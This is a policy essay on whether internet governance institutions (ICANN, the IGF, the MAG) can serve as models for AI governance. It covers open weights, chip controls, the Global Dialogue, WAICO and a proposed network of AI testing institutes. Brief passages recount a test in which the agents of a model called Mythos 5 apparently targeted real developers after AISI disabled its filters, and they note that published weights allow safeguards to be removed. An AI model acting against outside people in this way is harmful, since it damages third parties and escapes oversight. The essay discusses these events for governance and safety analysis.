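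This matters for deciding who should answer for the damage. At Davos, Harari discussed whether AI agents should have legal personhood to clarify responsibility, as Kleinwächter noted in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in January 2026* (2026). The AISI case gives little reason to go that far, because organisations could be held responsible. Cerf's proposal suits the case better. He would make providers liable and design agents' communication protocols so that investigators can tell which agent caused which outcome.

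AISI could have prevented the worst of it by requiring a person to approve every message or piece of code that an agent sent to the outside world, but the agents would have lost much of the speed that makes them useful. At the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, participants wanted humans to keep the final decision in law enforcement, healthcare, the labour market and military uses. That will be hard to apply to agents that work through hundreds of small steps, few of which look like decisions when viewed separately.

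### No root to manage

In DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), Kleinwächter divides the debate into two camps. The first, mainly people from the internet community, wants to develop that community's principles further for AI. The second, made up of people from business, technology companies, computer science and mathematics, regards AI as a new phenomenon that needs new principles. It argues that domain names and IP addresses require coordinated management, whereas the critical resources of AI, data and algorithms, "cannot be compared to the DNS" (the domain name system) and by their nature escape global coordination.

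Kleinwächter attributes this objection to the second camp, and his remarks about not reinventing the wheel place him in the first. But he does not answer the objection. It deserves an answer because it challenges the case for inheriting internet governance institutions more directly than anything he says about risk.

He also divides the camps too neatly, since people with long experience of internet governance make much the same argument. Chris McElroy, who took part in several internet governance working groups, wrote in CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, "ICANN manages a root that must be unique. AI has no root." He left open whether this makes AI easier or harder to govern. In a comment below the article, Mark Datysgeld explained that whoever controls the root has power over everyone because everyone needs it. Language model users don't depend on a single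 system in this way, since they can copy a model that its developer has released, retrain it and run it themselves, and so avoid rules they dislike.

Charles Mok's reply to McElroy on CircleID adds a point about funding. Because each domain name must lead to one place, registries and registrars can charge for it, and part of that income goes to ICANN, which uses it to fund its operations, open participation and training. Mok writes that "AI is not like the Internet". An ICANN for AI would have no unique resource to manage and no obvious source of income.

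Cerf also regards the internet and AI as "different beasts", but he did not rule out coordination for AI. At the 2025 workshop he compared a chain of AI agents to the party game in which a whispered sentence gets garbled as it passes from player to player. Common protocols could prevent that. But rival protocols can exist side by side, unlike the internet's single root, and Roxana Radu, another speaker, thought the largest AI companies preferred to set their own standards rather than negotiate common ones.

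At the same workshop, Drake, who wrote the first draft of the Tunis definition, suggested asking where governments and companies actually need international rules. States had to agree on radio frequencies, for example, because their signals would otherwise interfere, and telephone networks needed common standards to exchange calls. For AI, he found it "not entirely clear" which activities absolutely require coordination. Two laboratories can train models on different data with different methods, and both models will work.

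Chips look like a better counterpart to the domain name system than data or algorithms. They are physical and scarce, and developers need large numbers of them to train the most capable models. A few companies dominate the supply. Nvidia in the United States designs most of the advanced AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds machines TSMC depends on. Governments have power over all three through export controls, which the United States has used since 2022 to limit China's access.

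But control over chips works differently from control over domain names. Everybody, including rivals, gains from a single list of domain names, while a chip that goes to one laboratory is not available to another. IPv4 addresses are more like chips because they are scarce and registries ration them, which can lead to bitter disputes, as the AFRINIC lawsuits showed. But an address, unlike a chip, has value only because other networks recognise the allocation. The nearest precedent in internet history for control over chips is probably the US Commerce Department's old veto over the root zone file.

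Datysgeld doubts that computing power will be a reliable point of control. He lists it among the things governments can influence, along with large distribution platforms and public purchasing, but notes that open models can already do a wide range of legal and illegal work on a consumer graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory. Restrictions on chips can slow the training of the next powerful model but do little about models that people have already downloaded.

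### Open models and dangerous ones

Kleinwächter favours open source because of his idea of "sharing", but if AI is as risky as he says, some models may be too dangerous to share. He makes both points in the same short statement and does not say which should take priority.

The dispute is mostly about a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run and alter the model. In a February 2026 speech that Kleinwächter quotes in the April to June DENIC review, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued that AI benefits the world only when developers share it, and that millions of young people could make open code better and safer. At the 2025 workshop, Hadia Elminiawi, speaking from an African perspective, doubted that it was responsible to give everyone unrestricted access to tools that could help build weapons.

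Mythos 5, the model behind most of the incidents in the AISI test, is a good example for her side. Anthropic has not released it to the public. It offers the model by invitation through Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI could switch off the filters because it was a trusted testing partner. If Anthropic had published the weights, anyone with enough computing power could have tried to remove the safeguards, and no monitoring team could have stopped the run. A company can also release a withheld model later, but nobody can recall published weights once others have copied them.

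Kleinwächter should consider the drawbacks of secrecy, because he has warned against letting any single group dictate how AI is governed, and a company that withholds a model alone chooses who may use it. Defenders who aren't invited have to do without the tool. Outside testing reduces this problem, since AISI could examine Mythos 5 without its weights becoming public, but outsiders still need the company's permission.

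Elminiawi suggested a compromise in which developers would publish their safety guardrails as open source but could keep their models closed. This would preserve much of Kleinwächter's idea of sharing. The 2005 definition covers shared principles, rules and procedures, and developers can share test methods, safeguards and incident reports without releasing a dangerous model. Kleinwächter would have to give up open source as a general requirement and judge each release by its risks, but he could still prefer openness for most models, which pose no comparable danger.

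### What regulators would change

The EU already has the kind of regulator Kleinwächter's argument calls for. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office became responsible for ensuring that providers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act, with help from national authorities. Chatbot providers must tell users they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must carry a label. A board of the 27 member states is the highest body, and a panel of experts advises it.

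At ICANN the roles are reversed. Companies, engineers and civil society groups make policy there, and governments advise them through a committee. The Tunis definition can fit both arrangements because it gives each group a "respective role" without specifying who makes the final decision. The principles apply less fully to AI. A regulator can consult widely and publish its reasons, but it cannot wait for consensus with a company before banning its product.

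The institutions of internet governance carry over least to AI, partly because AI has no equivalent of the domain name system's root. ICANN can govern largely through contracts because a registry needs an entry in the root zone file. No AI developer depends on such a common list, so binding rules for AI need the force of law. Even ICANN had some help from the state at the start. Pisanty recalled that domain name companies agreed to work with civil society and engineers partly because they feared strict competition rules from the US government. He asked why OpenAI, Google or Meta would agree to limit themselves today. The threat of regulation is one plausible answer.

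## Linking the internet and AI bodies at the United Nations

Kleinwächter's institutional proposal, in his April 2026 statement on CircleID, is for two existing bodies to send each other a liaison, a non-voting representative who passes on information. One is the MAG, the advisory group that plans the IGF's programme. The other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts write a yearly report for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He does not ask the UN to give any body powers like ICANN's over AI.

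His reason is that people now discuss the same questions in more and more places. He welcomes this up to a point, because more discussion brings more ideas, and he expects quantum computing and data from the human brain to lead to more venues. But he fears that closed communities will form, lose track of one another and repeat each other's work. He calls liaisons "the easiest way" to prevent this, since the two bodies could appoint them informally.

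Liaisons between bodies are familiar in internet governance. ICANN's board, on which Kleinwächter sat, includes non-voting liaisons from its Governmental Advisory Committee and from the engineers who write internet standards.

### From Brussels to Nairobi

The MAG's working group on strategy had similar ideas. According to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment January to March 2026* (2026), it had suggested liaisons to UN and other international talks on cybersecurity, digital trade and human rights, and wanted close coordination with the Global Dialogue.

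EuroDIG, the European regional forum on internet governance, met in Brussels on 26 May and included Kleinwächter's version in its published messages. It hoped that liaisons between the MAG and the panel would help to "resolve confusion about AI governance". The message wrongly attributes the panel to the WSIS+20 review instead of the Global Digital Compact.

The MAG met in Nairobi from 24 to 26 June and postponed the discussion, Kleinwächter reported for DENIC. His July to August review for DENIC covers four more MAG meetings, 728 submissions for the next IGF and a dispute over new "Internet Governance Labs", but no decision on liaisons. The IGF opens in Nairobi on 14 December 2026. Its Kenyan hosts had proposed the theme "Governing the Future of Intelligence", but some MAG members thought "governing" sounded too much like government, and others pointed out that "intelligence" also refers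 to spying. The final theme, as given by APC (2026), an international network of civil society groups, is "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence", which returns the internet to the title and makes AI the context.

The panel may be the wrong partner for the MAG. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the panel's co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations, because these would politicise its evidence. The MAG plans conference sessions, so it has more in common with the people who plan the Global Dialogue. In Derechos Digitales' *Letter to UN AI Global Dialogue Co Chairs Procedural Recommendations* (2026), written in the same month as Kleinwächter's statement, civil society groups asked the Dialogue's co-chairs to appoint a civil society liaison to help them before, during and after the meeting, and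 cited the MAG as a model. Kleinwächter's choice does have one advantage, because the panel has a three-year mandate, while the General Assembly has authorised only one more session of the Dialogue.

The panel's caution is also a problem for his larger request that it define AI governance. The 2005 quarrel over "respective roles" showed that any definition assigning roles to states and companies is partly a political recommendation. If the panel wrote one, governments that did not help draft it could easily ignore it.

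### Two groups of forty

To show how little the two fields overlap, Kleinwächter compares the members of the two bodies. He finds no internet expert on the panel except its co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate who also co-chaired the IGF's Leadership Panel. He says the reverse is true of the MAG, which also has 40 members. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in May 2026* (2026) lists internet veterans among the MAG's members, including Olaf Kolkman of the Internet Society and Jordan Carter, who, together with Konstantinos Komaitis, has argued for keeping internet governance separate from the governance of technologies such as AI. A liaison from the MAG would therefore represent a group whose members may disagree about how closely the two fields belong together.

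A head count is weak evidence, since a scientific panel on AI should consist mostly of AI experts. The bodies' subjects overlap far more than their members do. The IGF already had a policy network on AI. In June, after reviewing more than 60 proposals, the MAG chose AI again as the subject of one of four new networks, according to CADE's *IGF MAG approves four Policy Networks for 2026* (2026). The new networks replace the old ones and are supposed to produce results that policymakers can use.

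There is better evidence that the two groups of people rarely meet. In *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026), who work with both groups, find that too many leading participants in AI governance are "unfamiliar with — or uninterested in" the history of internet governance. The organisations also pay little attention to one another. When ministers from the OECD's Global Partnership on AI met in New Delhi in February 2026, they referred to the G7's work and to the international AI summits but did not mention the UN's work.

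Kleinwächter counts seven such platforms for AI, all poorly connected, including a papal encyclical. The liaisons he proposes would tie the IGF to only one of the seven. The UN also has a coordinating body, the UN Group on the Information Society, made up of 31 UN organisations. In May 2026 it decided to set up a consultation group of 15 to 20 people from governments, companies, civil society and the technical community. This attempt at coordination adds another body that needs coordinating. Critics also think that strengthening the UN Group gives governments more weight, because its members are intergovernmental organisations, which is a reason to prefer a direct link through the MAG.

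### Information conferences and the Cold War

Kleinwächter judges the UN's chances of success on AI by its earlier attempts to deal with information. In 1946 the General Assembly called freedom of information a fundamental human right and decided to hold a conference on it, which met in Geneva in 1948. He considers the conference a failure because the early Cold War blocked any universal agreement. In the 1970s and 1980s, after the arrival of communication satellites, developing countries demanded a "New World Information and Communication Order". The debate became a conflict between media control and the free flow of information. The United States left UNESCO, and the project ended in 1991.

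In his account, WSIS succeeded because it came at a better time, when many governments believed that globalisation would benefit everyone and that companies and civil society should help make policy. He thinks great powers have now gone back to zero-sum games, in which one side gains only what the other loses.

Earlier negotiations did not simply follow the political climate. Delegates at the 1948 conference failed to agree on a general treaty, but they helped to draft the article on free expression in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. WSIS reached agreement even though it opened in the year of the Iraq war, but the agreement left American control of the root zone in place, so the United States gave up very little. If the political climate does decide the outcome for AI, the outlook is poor, because the United States and China treat AI as a race.

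Governments still cooperated on some matters during the Cold War, as the disarmament agreements cited in the Potsdam Call show. ITU members also kept allocating radio frequencies throughout the period, since interference would have hurt everyone. The two failed information projects were harder because they required governments to agree on what people may publish and hear, which was one of the issues that divided them in the Cold War.

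This suggests that rivalry will do the most damage where AI talks touch on political values, and less where both powers face the same danger. Statements at the Global Dialogue fit the first half of that prediction. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law. The recurring theme was wider access to the technology.

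The second half is still a hope. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise expected little of substance from the General Assembly unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. Their examples were incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the reporting of risks that AI poses to the financial system.

### The Dialogue in Geneva

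Before the Dialogue met, Kleinwächter thought it "could become a success story", with two reservations: American opposition and competing platforms.

In February 2026 the United States had already voted against the resolution that appointed the panel's members. At the AI summit in New Delhi that month, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States has also proposed rewriting an ITU resolution on artificial intelligence. According to a summary on CircleID, the proposal would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and forbid the ITU to support AI governance, regulation or ethics.

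Still, the United States took part in the Dialogue. A senior adviser from Kratsios's office spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the country as absent or peripheral, and peripheral is the accurate word. Two American academics sit on the panel, and Kleinwächter had expected US companies to take part in Geneva. The UN therefore still has access to American expertise, but Washington's position makes commitments that bind American companies very unlikely.

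The United Nations counted more than 3,000 participants on 6 and 7 July, including delegations from 163 countries, six heads of state and government and more than 60 ministers. EJIL: Talk! reports 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. More than 1,000 companies, civil society groups and other organisations were also represented, so the meeting was at least open in the way Kleinwächter wants.

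The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that they saw views converging on four points: AI holds promise if people weigh its benefits against its risks; countries differ greatly in their capacity to develop and govern it; human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout a system's life; and "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone". Kleinwächter had written almost the same thing as the fourth point in April.

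This is encouraging for Kleinwächter, but the co-chairs were recording their own impressions, and no government had to accept the wording. Their point about human rights is hard to reconcile with the statements that left the subject out. Priorities also differed in the written consultations before the meeting, where governments were the only group to put capacity-building first and most others chose safety.

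The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) traces the difficulty to the inclusion of every country, which is the forum's main strength because it provides legitimacy but also makes it harder to get beyond the lowest common denominator. Aneja and Gupta are more critical, arguing that researchers and civil society have already documented many of the harms and that the Dialogue has no authority to turn more talk into enforceable commitments. Critics have made much the same complaint about the IGF for twenty years.

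### A treaty without companies or civil society

Kleinwächter's second reservation was about competing platforms, above all China's plan for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In his April to June review, he described it as a "non-governmental" organisation and noted that its statutes, membership and mandate were unclear. Twenty-nine countries then made it an intergovernmental organisation by signing a treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The treaty gives non-state representatives no role. By the end of August, WAICO had 38 members, none of them Western.

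WAICO's omission of the multistakeholder principle is a bigger problem for Kleinwächter's argument than American hostility. The US government rejects global AI governance in any form, whereas WAICO's members want it, and some of them know the multistakeholder principle well. Brazil hosted both NETmundial conferences, and Kenya will host the IGF five months after signing the WAICO treaty. Evidently a government can support the multistakeholder model for the internet and still prefer a treaty between states for AI.

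WAICO may matter little. Speakers in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said it was more about appearances than clear commitments, and that China had helped other countries build capacity mainly by releasing open models. China also says it wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, and UN Secretary-General Guterres spoke at the Shanghai conference the day after the signing.

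Kleinwächter reports the view that WAICO is China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. He dates Pax Silica to 2024, but the US launched it in December 2025, five months after China proposed WAICO. Several participants in the same discussion feared that the two groups would split the debate into American and Chinese camps. Non-voting liaisons between UN bodies can do little to prevent such a split.

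### Survival without authority

The value of a link to the IGF also depends on the IGF's influence. Joanna Kulesza, a law professor in Łódź, argues in CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* (2026) that the multistakeholder model is "formally intact" but that power has moved elsewhere. Governments, she writes, increasingly shape the internet through criminal law, security policy and alliances. They made the IGF permanent, but "permanence has not translated into authority".

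Her example is the abuse of domain names, for instance in online fraud. Criminal lawyers discuss it in terms of offences, evidence and jurisdiction, while technical bodies discuss prevention and contracts. The two groups rarely refer to each other, and the companies that run the infrastructure have to satisfy both. This supports Kleinwächter's warning about closed communities, but it is also awkward for him, because these communities developed within internet governance despite the forums that were supposed to bring them together.

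The IGF never had authority to lose, so Kulesza is partly judging it by a task that governments refused to give it. An expert meeting in April 2026 made 68 recommendations aimed at making the IGF more useful, including planning several years ahead and producing results that policymakers can act on.

Her other point, that the model arose when trust was higher and policies were converging, and that those conditions have changed, is harder to answer. Kleinwächter gives much the same account of WSIS in his own history. If those conditions explain the model's success, copying its procedures will not reproduce that success without them. His best reply is the review of December 2025, when governments reaffirmed the model despite their rivalry. Institutions can outlive the conditions they were founded in, which favours using the IGF for AI over founding something new. But the review is little evidence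 of whether the IGF can influence governments that would rather act alone.

Kleinwächter finds further proof of resilience in the recovery of AFRINIC, the African address registry, where Mike Silber, a former ICANN director, will become chief executive in January 2027. Outsiders were too involved in the recovery for it to show that the community can manage alone. It does support the more modest claim that dividing a job among several organisations limits the damage when one fails, since the other four regional registries kept their boards through AFRINIC's troubles.

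### A network of AI institutes

Konstantinos Komaitis builds on this division of labour, though he takes it from the internet's wider history. He had already argued for learning from that history in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance* (Komaitis, 2023). A call signed in September 2026 by leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries prompted his newer article. The leaders wanted mandatory testing and independent evaluation of the most advanced models before release. They also proposed exploring a new international institution that could set standards, support verification and convene states when a model's capabilities crossed a threshold.

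Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the testing but has doubts about the institution. His main example is the Morris worm, a program that disrupted large parts of the internet in 1988. The first response was uncoordinated. An American coordination centre opened afterwards, but it did not become a world authority. Networks, industries and countries set up their own response teams, and in 1990 some of these formed an association, FIRST, to share information across borders.

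He wants the same pattern for AI. National and regional institutes would test models, investigate incidents and challenge companies' claims. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a problem with a local language that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. Common standards would make results from London and Nairobi comparable, and news of a flaw found in one country would reach the others. He wants to make sure that no single actor controls the knowledge needed to govern AI, not to give everyone an equal seat. He explicitly does not want to recreate ICANN, because control over AI is far more concentrated.

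This would do more than Kleinwächter's liaisons, which connect people who discuss AI but give them no way to check what companies tell them. The comparison with FIRST is weak, though, because a response team usually works with the owner of the network it protects, while an AI institute needs access to a model that belongs to someone else. Komaitis recognises this and asks for controlled access, but a network of institutes cannot compel it, or stop a release that its members consider dangerous. Governments still need legal powers for that. Rival governments may also need an inspector that neither side controls, which is a better argument for a central institution than Komaitis allows.

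### What ICANN and the IGF could pass on

One small part of ICANN's work, accrediting companies that register domain names, might also be useful for AI, although AI has no root for a similar body to coordinate. Komaitis's network would need somebody to accredit the institutes that handle the most dangerous models. ICANN's accreditation matters because a company without it cannot register names directly in domains such as .com. Accreditation of AI institutes would have a similar effect only if developers or the law denied unaccredited institutes access to the models.

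The Global Dialogue already provides open discussion, as the IGF does, but it lacks an organisation that works between meetings. Two ambassadors chaired the first session, and new co-chairs will prepare the second. The IGF, by contrast, has the MAG, year-round policy networks and more than 170 national and regional forums. Aneja and Gupta want regular regional meetings to help set the Dialogue's priorities. Pielemeier and colleagues recommend building on the IGF's network for such purposes. They also warn that WSIS has produced few tangible results, and want the Dialogue to obtain commitments and track whether governments and companies keep them.

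The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. That autumn the General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact and decide what happens to the Dialogue and the panel. If it keeps the panel but lets the Dialogue lapse, the panel will need another audience for its reports. The IGF would be the obvious choice, because it is a permanent UN forum that already spends much of its time on AI.
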